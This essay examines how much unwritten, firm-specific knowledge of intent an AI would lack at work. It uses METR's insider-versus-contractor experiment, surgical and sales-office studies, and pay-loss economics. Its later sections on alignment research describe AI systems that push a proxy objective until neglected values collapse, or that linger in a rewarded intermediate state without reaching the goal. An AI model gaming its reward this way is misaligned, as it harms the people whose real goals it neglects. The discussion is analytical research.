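Albanie's rule of thumb that an insider works ten times as fast as an outsider comes from a small experiment in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper he was commenting on. It is the only one of these studies in which insiders, outsiders and AI worked on the same jobs.

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues, which are short notes asking for a fix or a change, from one of METR's code repositories. METR's maintainers, the staff who look after that code, had already resolved these issues as part of their normal work, and the researchers knew how long that had taken. They then gave issues to outside contractors and to three AI models from 2024. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so they split it.

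Maintainers graded each change as they would a colleague's code. It scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small corrections first, and 0 if someone would have to rethink it. The AI scores below are averages over at least five attempts.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o1 |
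|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | About 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | None | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | None | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The well-known range of 5 to 18 comes from four comparisons, and in one of them the contractor did a slightly different version of the job. The lowest ratio is also too low, because the contractor on issue 8 spent nearly two hours on a change that the maintainers could not accept without corrections.

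Issue 8 shows how much an insider can leave out. Its text is a single sentence saying that the "hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". (Bootstrapping means resampling the data many times to estimate a result's uncertainty.) A maintainer would know which weights the sentence refers to, where they belong in the code and why they matter. Issue 11, which was even simpler, asked for plain comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, while the contractor took an hour and a half and the AI models failed in nearly all of about 30 attempts.

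Kwa and colleagues conclude that contractors' times predict the AI results better than maintainers' times do. They base this on a formula in which a model's chance of completing a task is

1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For o1, *h* was about 39 minutes. It should usually manage a five-minute job and usually fail at one of 93 minutes, and it never came close on issue 11. Issue 8 also fits the contractor's time better. On issue 1 and the second part of issue 9, however, o1 scored over 0.8 on jobs that took contractors more than an hour, as if they really were five-minute jobs. For o1, then, the contractors' times fit two of the four jobs and the maintainers' times fit the other two. GPT-4o, which did badly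 on everything, fits the contractors' times more neatly.

The AI half of the experiment is out of date in any case. By May 2026, METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about 25 times o1's. Today's models would presumably do much better on these six jobs. The gap between maintainers and contractors doesn't depend on the model, but a sample of four is weak evidence of how large it is in other offices.

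Maintainers also agreed with one another more than contractors did when grading the same work. Their marks had a correlation of around 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. Maintainers took about three and a half minutes to reach a verdict, while contractors took about eight. The maintainers seem to have shared a standard for what was good enough, which is a kind of knowledge of intent that experienced programmers from outside did not have.

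### Learning the firm and learning the trade

A newcomer may be slow because she doesn't know the firm or because she doesn't know the trade. METR's contractors had both problems. They were skilled professionals with around five years' relevant experience on average, but some had to ask what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data) or remind themselves what bootstrapping meant. Many people outside METR know these things. A contractor who used the same tools every day would probably have been quicker, so the ratios overstate how much of the maintainers' speed advantage came from knowing METR's own code.

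Kwa and colleagues noticed the opposite pattern in the AI models, which consistently knew the tools and techniques but got lost in the larger context of a working codebase. This would be expected of systems trained on public documentation with no experience of working at METR. The contractors' handicap therefore can't be applied unchanged to an AI. A current model should have almost no handicap from unfamiliar tools, but its handicap from being new to the firm may be just as large as a contractor's.

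Even the second part mixes written and unwritten knowledge. Kwa and colleagues describe context as knowledge that experienced employees use but that is not in the task description and that most outside experts lack. When a maintainer fixes a bug, she may guess its cause from similar past bugs, find it quickly because she knows the code, and choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair based on her organisation's priorities. An AI can read the code in minutes, and the past bugs may be on record if someone described them properly. The priorities are the most likely to be unwritten, and they matter most when the task description leaves a choice open.

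The Swiss and German surveys separate knowledge of the firm from knowledge of the trade more cleanly, because the newcomers had mostly qualified in their occupation through an apprenticeship with national standards and exams. Muehlemann and Pfeifer infer that much of the training these recruits needed was specific to the firm. Aepli and colleagues agree, but also include skills specific to a product. If so, a qualified newcomer's ignorance of the firm costs between 11 and 17 weeks' pay. This should be an upper estimate, because a certificate doesn't guarantee experience with a particular machine or software that many other firms also use, and some of the time is spent getting to know people or waiting for a password.

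### Does the handicap shrink on longer jobs?

When a contractor takes 16 times as long over a five-minute fix, much of her time goes on things she has to do only once, such as setting up the software and learning her way around the code, so she would surely not need 16 months for a month's work. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts at other tasks and found that on those lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

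The four comparisons illustrate the point but can't prove it. The three five-minute jobs took contractors 81 minutes on average, and the 20-minute job took 113. A straight line through those two points implies a fixed time of about 70 minutes, plus a little over two minutes for every minute a maintainer would need. The first part of issue 9 took a maintainer nearly four hours, so on this line a contractor would have needed about nine and a half hours, or 2.4 times as long. But that job is one of the two with no contractor time to check this against, and the slope depends heavily on the contractor who didn't quite finish.

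The account manager who improves from 50% to 100% over 26 weeks shows the same pattern on a longer scale. If she keeps learning as she works, a job that would take an experienced colleague one week takes her nearly two. A 13-week job takes her 19 weeks, or 46% longer, and a 26-week job takes her 32.5 weeks, or only 25% longer. She never falls more than 6.5 weeks behind, however long the job is.

Long jobs often require more knowledge than short ones, which this arithmetic doesn't account for. Fixing a bug requires understanding one part of the code, while replacing the agency's whole system for client reports means dealing with every client's habits and every old argument. Misunderstanding the purpose of the work can also waste more time on a long job. If the account manager wrongly believes that the furniture chain wants to expand online, she will waste an afternoon on a short report and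 perhaps two months on an annual plan, unless someone checks her work along the way. So longer jobs probably reduce the handicap of not knowing how things are done, but they may not reduce the handicap of not knowing what the client wants.

For an AI, the answer depends on whether it keeps what it learns. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees start to be useful after about a month, and suggest that an AI able to handle month-long tasks could pick up context in the same way. METR's published time horizons can't show whether AIs are doing this, because they come from low-context tasks. METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. A model whose horizon is 16 hours rather than 39 minutes is far more capable, but it may have no more information about any particular firm.

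The account manager has to learn how the agency works only once, and then she works at full speed for years. An AI that kept good notes on the agency, or trained on its work, could do the same. One that starts afresh each time, like the models that frustrated Patel, would have to relearn the agency in every session. This would put it at the greatest disadvantage on quick jobs like the comments in issue 11, which an insider hardly thinks of as work.

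## How much has never been written down, with a worked estimate

An AI that had to relearn the agency every morning would lose little if the agency had written everything down, because it could read the files in seconds. Pay losses and onboarding costs can't show how much was written down, because they reflect both written and unwritten knowledge. When an account manager's employer closes, she loses the benefit of knowing the client's contract by heart and of knowing about the outlet shop, but only the contract was on file. To estimate what an AI would miss, one also needs to know what share of firm-specific knowledge isn't in any document.

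Nobody appears to have measured that share for office work. The nearest evidence comes from surgeons, a sales office and surveys of employees.

### What experts leave out

With practice, people stop thinking about many of the steps in a task and forget to mention them when they explain it. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering those steps. Typically, the interviewer takes an expert through the task and asks what she decides at each point and what would change her decision.

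In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe an emergency operation in which a surgeon puts a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. Four spoke from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them, and one was given a structured interview called a cognitive task analysis. The surgeons who spoke from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Having the instruments at hand helped. The interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, but with only one surgeon interviewed, it is hard to say how much of that was due to the method.

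A later study of a different operation breaks the omissions down by type. In a cricothyrotomy, a surgeon cuts an opening in the front of the neck so that a patient can breathe. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps, which the researchers had drawn up with the help of three other surgeons. These are the averages:

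| Type of step | On the list | Left out of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 |
| Actions | 27 | 14 |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 |
| All | 46 | 27.6, or 60% |

Even when the experts named an action, they seldom explained it. They described how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

The researchers then interviewed the same three experts, who described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting. Prompting therefore recovered about two fifths of the steps they had left out, but about a third of the full list was still missing.

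That last third is not tacit in the narrow sense, because a step got onto the list only if some surgeon could state it. Together, the surgeons could state more than any one of them could alone. Steps that none of them could put into words are missing from the list, so 60% understates what the lessons lacked. It may also overstate how much is unwritten, since a textbook can contain steps that a teacher forgets, although no textbook covers the outlet shop.

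Once someone has drawn these steps out, other people can learn them. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, covers training that taught such material through courses, software and phone apps. Five studies tested trainees' knowledge of a procedure before and after training, without a comparison group, and all five found an improvement. Almost any training would have produced some improvement, so these results show that people can teach the material but not that it is complete.

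### What office workers report

Before showing anyone a video about AI, Cullen and colleagues asked 1,039 American workers how much expertise they had that their employer's documents and training materials did not contain, and that the employer might lose if they left. In areas such as dealing with clients, managing projects and analysing data, more than 80% said they had some or a lot, and at least 40% said they had a lot.

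The question fits the definition of unwritten knowledge well, but the answers show how many people have such knowledge, not how much they have. "A lot" could mean a tenth of what someone knows about the job or nine tenths. Respondents may also have overstated what they know, because most people like to think their employer would miss them. And 72% of the sample managed somebody, so they may have had more unwritten knowledge than the average employee.

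Some of this knowledge is written down, but outside the employer's systems. About 59% of the workers had useful information in personal email or chat accounts, and 60% had some in prompts they had typed into AI tools on their own accounts. Employers also hold records that few people would think of as documentation. In the same survey, 35% of workers believed that their employer recorded audio, and 26% believed that it recorded their screens. A new account manager will not listen to two years of client calls to find out what the finance director dislikes. An AI could search the transcripts in minutes, so the share of knowledge out of reach may be smaller for an AI than for a person.

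Workers can also write down a lot in a short time if asked. In about an hour, the professionals in Song and colleagues' experiment worked through their simulated case, explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then turned this into a "skill", a set of facts, procedures and conditional rules for an AI agent to follow. The participants could correct the result but generally changed little.

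Nobody then tested the skill on a new case to see what it lacked, which makes the result less encouraging. If surgeons overlook half of an operation they perform themselves, a sales manager reading a list of her own rules may also miss the gaps. The employers were also imaginary, so the participants had no office history to leave out. Sixteen of the 61 said they worried that their knowledge would lose its context. One thought the extracted skills would work for "simple, straight forward conversations" but not for anything that needed nuance.

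Some knowledge that people could put into words will stay unwritten because they refuse to share it. When Song and colleagues asked 30 participants to share their knowledge with AI systems, seven refused. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a much larger trial, now under way, in which a consulting firm is inviting about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. The firm is offering half of them recognition, better promotion prospects and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The trial's main outcome is whether people sign up, so it should reveal more about their willingness to share than about how much they know.

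### Know-how that colleagues had never passed on

Valuable knowledge can fail to spread even when people could put it into words. The best evidence comes from a company that sells television, phone and internet services to people who call in. Its phone system assigned calls at random among available agents, so no agent got better customers than others in the same division. Even so, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

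*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 653 of these agents, each of whom had a partner. One group of pairs received worksheets for describing problems, such as the week's most difficult call, and writing down each other's advice. Pairs who filled them in could meet again over a free lunch. A second group could earn rewards for raising their joint sales, a third had both the meetings and the rewards, and a fourth only saw their joint results displayed.

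During the four-week experiment, revenue per call rose by 24% among agents who had the meetings and by 13% among those who had only the rewards. Twenty weeks later, the agents who had met were still selling 18% to 21% more than the comparison groups, while the effect of rewards alone had vanished. Extra effort would probably have faded once the experiment ended, so the lasting gain looks like learning. The gain was largest for weak sellers paired with strong partners. The same team, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues, described the average gain more cautiously in the journal version of the study, as over 15%.

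Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained usable know-how, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or what to do when a customer has trouble with the credit check. Others offered only encouragement, like "stay positive". The good sellers could evidently explain their methods in a short meeting, but their colleagues had not asked, which one agent put down to an "intimidation factor". This know-how was worth a lot of money, and Collins would call it relational tacit knowledge.

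Nearly everything the agents shared seems to have been know-how. Everyone already understood that the company wanted to sell more, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often people don't know what their employer wants.

Pay can greatly understate the value of knowledge. The agents who met earned $35 to $43 a week more, while the company's revenue rose by $580 to $720 a week for each of them. They received only about 6% of the extra revenue that came from what they had learned. Their share of the extra profit was surely higher, but anyone who valued this know-how by the agents' wages would have missed most of its value.

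### Knowledge that no single person has

Interviewing every expert would still not produce a full account of how a company works. In Ruthanne Huising's *Moving off the Map*, employees who mapped their own organisation had assumed its operations were designed and fairly stable, but discovered that people were continually producing them through their dealings with one another. Mollick's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* quotes a passage in which a manager takes the chief executive through one of these maps. The chief executive had never seen such a picture of his own company, and he put his head on the table. Huising's *Can you know too much about your organization?* (2019) suggests that a close look at a firm may reveal years of workarounds and "political truces", much as Nelson and Winter would have expected.

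These companies had no document describing how the work got done, and no employee could have dictated one. The teams still produced their maps, so much of this knowledge could be written down but hadn't been. Huising doesn't give a percentage.

Knowledge can also be stored in a firm's equipment and procedures. The economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson studied a car assembly plant that improved quickly as it gained experience. They concluded that workers were an important channel for this learning but did not retain most of it themselves, which fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving its work. Economists call such knowledge organisation capital when it is durable and specific to the firm. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) attribute early productivity gains from AI to investment that builds more organisation capital.

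A worker who loses her job does not take this knowledge with her, and her successor does not have to replace it, so neither pay losses nor onboarding costs include it. This mostly helps an AI that takes over one person's work, because it has the same forms, checklists and colleagues. An AI that replaced a whole department might lose whatever the department kept in its handovers and habits.

### From pay losses to an estimate

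Five numbers turn a displaced worker's pay loss into a rough value for what an AI would still not know about its principal's wishes after reading every document in the firm:

V = (L × s ÷ b) × u × k.

Here L is the long-run loss as a percentage of pay, s is the share of that loss due to firm-specific skill, b is the worker's share of the return on that skill, u is the unwritten share, and k is the share of the unwritten knowledge that is knowledge of intent.

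Suppose L is 12%, s is 0.3 and b is 0.5. The worker has lost 3.6% of her pay because her firm-specific skill no longer counts. If she was getting only half of the return, the skill was worth twice that, or 7.2% of pay, to her and her employer together. Now suppose u is 0.6 and k is 0.5. The unwritten part is worth 4.3% of pay, and the unwritten knowledge of intent about 2.2%. For someone who earns $60,000, that knowledge of intent is worth roughly $1,300 a year, or a little under an hour's work a week.

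Audoly and colleagues cite the 12% from research on American men who had been with their employer for more than three years. It measures the fall in the present value of their earnings, meaning the sum of all future earnings with later years counting for less. That includes earnings lost while out of work, which have nothing to do with the value of knowing a firm. The 0.3 is a share of wage losses in Germany. Those losses were more than 10% at first and still 6% to 7% after ten years, so about 8% would match the 0.3 better than 12% does. With 8%, the firm-specific skill is worth 4.8% of pay instead of 7.2%, and the final figure drops from 2.2% to 1.4%.

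The worker's half share is an assumption. Becker's theory does not specify the share, and the nearest thing to an estimate is the bargaining weight in Audoly and colleagues' model, which came out at about 0.8. That weight is the share of the total gain from a new match that goes to a worker hired out of unemployment, and it may not equal her share of the return on what she learns later. If the two shares were equal, the 7.2% would fall to 4.5%. The sales office evidence suggests, by contrast, that the worker's share is much smaller and the knowledge is worth more.

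The same model allows a check that doesn't depend on how the two sides divide the gains. A simulated worker's firm-specific skill has seven levels, and each step up raises her output by about 4.5%. Her chance of moving up is 0.9% a month, so in ten years she climbs about one step on average and produces roughly 5% more than she would without that step, which is close to the 4.8% above. But both numbers come from one model and one set of German records, so the match shows only that the arithmetic is consistent. At the top level her output would be 30% higher than at the bottom, but at that rate the average worker would need more than 50 years with the firm to get there.

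For the unwritten share, I used 0.6, the fraction that the three surgeons left out of their lessons. It comes from a tiny sample in the wrong kind of workplace. Multiplying by it also assumes that an unwritten item is worth as much as a written one, which probably makes the result too low. A newcomer can learn anything in the manual within weeks, so a veteran is probably more valuable than her successor mostly because she knows things the manual lacks.

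Nobody has measured the share that is knowledge of intent, so 0.5 is a guess. It would be far too high for the surgeons and sales agents, whose goals were obvious. It might be too low for the agency's account manager, because much of what she knows is what one client and one boss will accept.

| | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run loss, L | 6% | 12% | 11% | Measured: German wages, American earnings, hourly wages in Washington State |
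| Share due to firm-specific skill, s | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.83 | Low and middle from models of German pay; high counts everything except the lost employer premium |
| Worker's share of the return, b | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Low case estimated in a model; the others assumed |
| *Value of firm-specific skill* | *1%* | *7.2%* | *28%* | |
| Unwritten share, u | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.73 | Measured, but on surgeons: steps still missing after prompting, all steps omitted in lessons, decisions omitted in lessons |
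| Part that is knowledge of intent, k | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Assumed |
| *Unwritten knowledge of intent* | *0.08%* | *2.2%* | *15%* | |

The high case counts both the whole match effect in Washington and the direct effect of displacement as knowledge. Good fit and luck probably explain much of the match effect, so the high case's 28% is more of an upper bound than a serious estimate.

The highest result is nearly 200 times the lowest, but to reach either end, every input has to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. One can allow for this by taking the logarithm of the ratio between each low value and its middle value, squaring these, adding them up and taking the square root. The result is the logarithm of the factor by which the answer might plausibly be too high. The same steps work for the high values, with L and s taken together because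 they come from one study. The resulting range, about 0.5% to 7% of pay, is still wide and depends on how the low and high values were chosen, but it suggests that unwritten knowledge of intent is worth a few percent of pay on average, rather than a third.

### Why the first day looks so different

Two percent of pay could reflect the same ignorance at a later stage as the gap at METR, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff on the same jobs, though the two figures are hard to reconcile at first. Economists usually measure long-run pay losses about five years after a layoff, when the worker has had plenty of time to learn how her new employer does things, while the contractors had only just arrived.

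Suppose a newcomer's output starts at a fraction g below an experienced colleague's, and that she catches up at an even rate over T weeks and stays for N weeks. Her average shortfall over the whole job is

gT ÷ 2N.

The new account manager who starts at half speed and catches up steadily over 26 weeks has an average shortfall of 25% during those weeks, or 2.5% over five years (0.25 × 26 ÷ 260). An AI that starts with the same gap but has no memory stays 50% short for all five years, so its average shortfall is 20 times as large.

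The contrast is starker on short jobs, because METR's contractors seemed to need about 70 minutes to get to know the code, and they would need that time again for each job. An AI may do the equivalent reading in seconds if the answers are in the files. If they aren't, more reading will not help, and the AI will give wrong answers rather than take longer.

Relearning also hides knowledge from the pay records altogether. If the account manager moves to another agency, learns its clients' habits in six months and becomes as useful as she was before, she may have no pay loss by her fifth year, and the formula would value her firm-specific skill at zero. Yet she could not have written a decent client report in her first week. Lasting pay losses reflect only the knowledge that workers fail to rebuild, which is just part of what an AI with no local information lacks.

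An AI that retains what it learns about the firm should therefore be only a few percent behind, while one that retains nothing will keep performing like a newcomer. Most firms will get a result between these two, because somebody will at least write the AI a briefing. If account managers forget as much as the surgeons did, a briefing written from memory would contain 44% of what the AI needs, and one based on a careful interview would contain 66%. Assuming that every item matters equally, those briefings would cut a 50% shortfall to 28% and 17% respectively. That is a big improvement for a morning's work, but the AI would still be well behind someone who has been there for a year.

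### Rare mistakes

An average is also a poor guide to mistakes that are rare and expensive. Say the furniture chain pays the agency $200,000 a year, and an account manager who doesn't know about the old argument has a 1 in 50 chance each year of putting the outlet shop back into a report and losing the client. The expected cost is $4,000 a year, about three times the $1,300 in the middle case. In most years, though, the mistake doesn't happen, so the knowledge looks worthless.

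Her pay is unlikely to reflect the risk, because her manager may not know that she prevents an argument every month. If she leaves and earns less elsewhere, her drop in pay will not include what her old employer loses when her successor offends a client.

The steps that prevent such accidents may be the ones people are most likely to leave out. The experts left out nearly three quarters of the decisions in the cricothyrotomy, but decisions made up only 5 of the 46 steps, so they hardly affect the 60% average. A trainee who has learned every movement but none of the decisions will do well only with typical patients.

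An AI can also repeat a mistake across more clients than a single employee can. Forty account managers who each misjudge something about their clients will mostly misjudge different things, and the agency can correct them one at a time. If one AI writes the reports for all forty clients and wrongly treats the last page as the place for bad news, it could make that mistake in all forty reports in the same week.

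## What text and feedback can reveal in principle

An AI that puts the bad news on the last page of forty client reports may be trying its best to please every client without knowing where they want it. Another AI might know where each client wants the bad news and not care. Both would produce bad reports, but only the first would improve if someone told it more about the clients.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. His example is an assistant who goes out to buy apples because she believes her employer likes them, when he prefers oranges. She is aligned because she is trying to get him what he wants. Learning that he prefers oranges would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano called this property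 "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

On this definition, lacking local knowledge makes an AI ignorant but doesn't mean it has failed to try. An AI that puts the outlet shop back into the furniture chain's report is in the same position as the assistant with the apples.

Training makes this line less clear. If developers reward an AI for pleasing raters who have never met the client, the raters' ignorance can become part of the AI's objective. The AI may then keep writing what raters like even after someone tells it that this client doesn't like it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats badly specified objectives and unequal information as separate sources of misalignment that often make each other worse. So it matters how much information about a particular principal the training signal can carry.

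### What pooled feedback hides

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model never receives. The rater's employer and the time of year are hidden context if the data doesn't record them. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets more points from each voter the higher that voter ranks it.

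Suppose there are three ways to write a monthly report, A, B and C. Sixty percent of firms rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each firm's first choice earns 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0.

| Version | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although most firms would rather have A. The raters don't assign points, but the options' win rates in their comparisons add up to the same totals. B beats A in 40% of comparisons and C in all of them, for a total of 1.4. A beats each of the others in 60%, for a total of 1.2. If every pair comes up equally often, a standard reward model fitted to unlimited data gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A. It therefore predicts that 58% of firms prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

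An AI with information about which kind of firm it was working for would give A to the first group and B to the second. Every firm would get its first choice, and the average would rise from 1.4 to 2. More ratings of the same kind would never close that gap, because they don't show which firms gave them.

B may still be a sensible choice for an AI that can't tell the firms apart, since nobody ranks it last. But comparisons don't show how strongly anyone prefers an answer. If A were worth 10 to the first group instead of 2, and nothing else changed, its average value would be 6 against 1.4 for B. Every firm would still make the same choices, so the reward model would still pick B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when context is hidden, no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer is worth most on average. In their hypothetical example, most customers of a college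 admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on customer feedback removes information that a minority badly needs.

Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking of answers if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's score. A rater's tiredness might have this effect, but a firm's standards don't, because they favour particular answers.

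Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a way to detect hidden context, by fitting a model that gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the information available to the model explained 89% of the variation in scores when all raters were judging helpfulness and 77% when all were judging harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two sets of ratings without labels, this fell to 53%. The method can indicate that something unseen is affecting the ratings, but not what it is. Because it relies on raters disagreeing, it can't detect a client's preferences if no rater knows about them.

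Labelling each comparison with the firm's name would solve the pooling problem in principle, if the firm supplies enough comparisons of its own. Some context would still be hidden, such as the phone call that may decide whether the agency's manager cuts a paragraph about falling sales.

### Objectives that leave something out

Feedback can also omit a standard, because nobody thought to include it or because it is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when pursuing an objective with such omissions does more harm than good.

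Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. Each of these gets a score, and total value is the sum of the four scores. Attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers give the system an objective covering only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

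Suppose, for illustration, that the site starts with scores of 1, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and that no score can fall below zero. As the system raises the first two scores, revenue and engagement, the total may rise at first. The highest possible total is 20, with every score at 5. But nothing makes the system stop there, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two scores are at zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

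In the general model, things can get much worse than this. Name any level of total value, however low, and the system will eventually push the total below it if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the named level.
- At least one of the omitted things can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, when the values and costs of different things add up, each further improvement in one thing is worth less, relative to its cost, than the last, and the cost of improving something further never approaches zero. The second condition fails in the website example above because variety can't go below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1.

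Offices often meet both conditions approximately, since time is short and a client's trust can fall a long way. If an agency rewards an AI only for fast, attractive reports, the AI gains by skipping the phone call that would have explained an odd figure. But leaving out the outlet shop takes no extra time and makes the report no less attractive, so the AI gains nothing by including it, and whether it follows that rule is a matter of chance. The theorem is about neglected standards that compete with the rewarded ones, and it assumes that the system keeps optimizing forever while nobody changes its objective.

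Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the system leaves everything outside its objective unchanged, any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. People can also revise the objective regularly, each time naming whatever they currently care about most, as long as the system works slowly enough for them to keep up and doesn't destroy things for no gain. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. In an office, though, the AI can't protect something it doesn't know about, and the manager has to notice what has gone wrong before she can revise the objective.

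Later work suggests that adding something to an objective can be as dangerous as omitting something. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a system receives a large reward M for reaching its goal, then has to wait a very long time for another chance. The designer also gives it M/20 for each moment it spends in an intermediate state that helps it reach the goal. The system then gets the most reward by staying in that state forever. Similarly, if an agency gave its AI a little credit for every client meeting because meetings tend to lead to contracts, the AI might keep arranging meetings instead of trying to win contracts.

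### Why watching someone is not enough

An AI could try to infer what people want from their behaviour instead of relying on stated objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what a person wants, even for an observer who can already predict everything that person will do.

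What someone does depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only the result. Take the manager who cuts the paragraph about falling sales. At least three absurd theories fit that decision and every other decision she will ever make:

- She wants nothing and acts purely out of habit.
- At each moment she wants to do precisely what she is doing, and she does it perfectly.
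- She hates everything she does and reliably picks the worst option.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it, and found that the absurd theories are among the simplest. They also argue that for any sensible account of what she wants, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. This part of the argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition. An AI that assumed nothing about how rational she is could not rule out serving her at least half as badly as the worst possible AI would.

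They conclude that an observer has to assume things that no observation can establish, such as that people usually choose what they want. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they evidently share many of these assumptions. A language model is trained on many explanations of what people wanted and where they made mistakes, so it has probably picked up much the same assumptions. It is unlikely to infer that the manager wants to alarm her clients, but choosing between sensible explanations of her behaviour is harder.

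Even an AI with otherwise good assumptions can misread a person's preferences if it is wrong about her circumstances. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a robot that watches someone buy an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts. The shopper had no real chance to judge the cheaper bag, but the robot doesn't realise this and concludes that she likes bright packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. Similarly, an AI might conclude that the agency likes its ugly old charts when the agency's software can't draw any others.

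People may also not yet know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that most methods for inferring preferences assume people already know their preferences and act on them more or less optimally. These methods can fail when people are still learning what they want. For example, a new client's first three rounds of comments may contradict one another because the client is still working out what to ask for.

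### Clues in how people have left things

An AI can also learn what people want from the state in which it finds things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Its owner, Alice, forgot to mention the vase. But she has been walking around that room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't mind breaking it.

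For each of many possible sets of preferences, their algorithm works out every way Alice could have behaved up to now and adds up the probabilities of those that would have left the room as it is. It then picks the preferences that make the present state most likely and combines them with her instructions. In small simulated worlds, this led the robot to walk round the vase. When the robot found a basket of apples near some trees, it inferred without any instruction that it should pick more.

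The method addresses Armstrong and Mindermann's point by assuming that Alice mostly does what serves her preferences, which is one of the assumptions they say an observer needs. A designer must also tell the robot in advance how the world works and which features might matter, including the number of broken vases.

By the same reasoning, the agency's twenty old reports without the outlet shop could be strong evidence that the omission was deliberate. Even if staff overlooked a shop one time in ten, the chance of doing so independently in all twenty reports would be one in 10²⁰. But people usually write a report by editing the previous one, so the twenty omissions may be copies of a single one, in which case the chance of an accident is about one in ten.

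Shah and colleagues show a limit of their method with a second room, where the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot can't tell from the intact vase whether she cares about it, and walks straight over the vase. The furniture chain's old reports are equally uninformative about a second outlet shop that opens next year. Sometimes two explanations fit equally well. When a battery is missing from the shelf and a toy train is running, the robot can hardly tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries.

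### When it pays to ask

Alice could have cleared up the confusion about the batteries in one sentence. Researchers use assistance games to study when an AI should ask. Fern and colleagues introduced these games in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, both under other names. In an assistance game, a person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it, so the AI has a reason to find out.

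Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues argue in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that training a model on ordinary preference feedback, which rewards single replies that raters like, discourages it from asking questions or hedging.

Asking is worthwhile if the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the cost of the question, is greater than the value of acting now:

Σₓ P(x) maxₐ V(a, x) − c > maxₐ Σₓ P(x) V(a, x).

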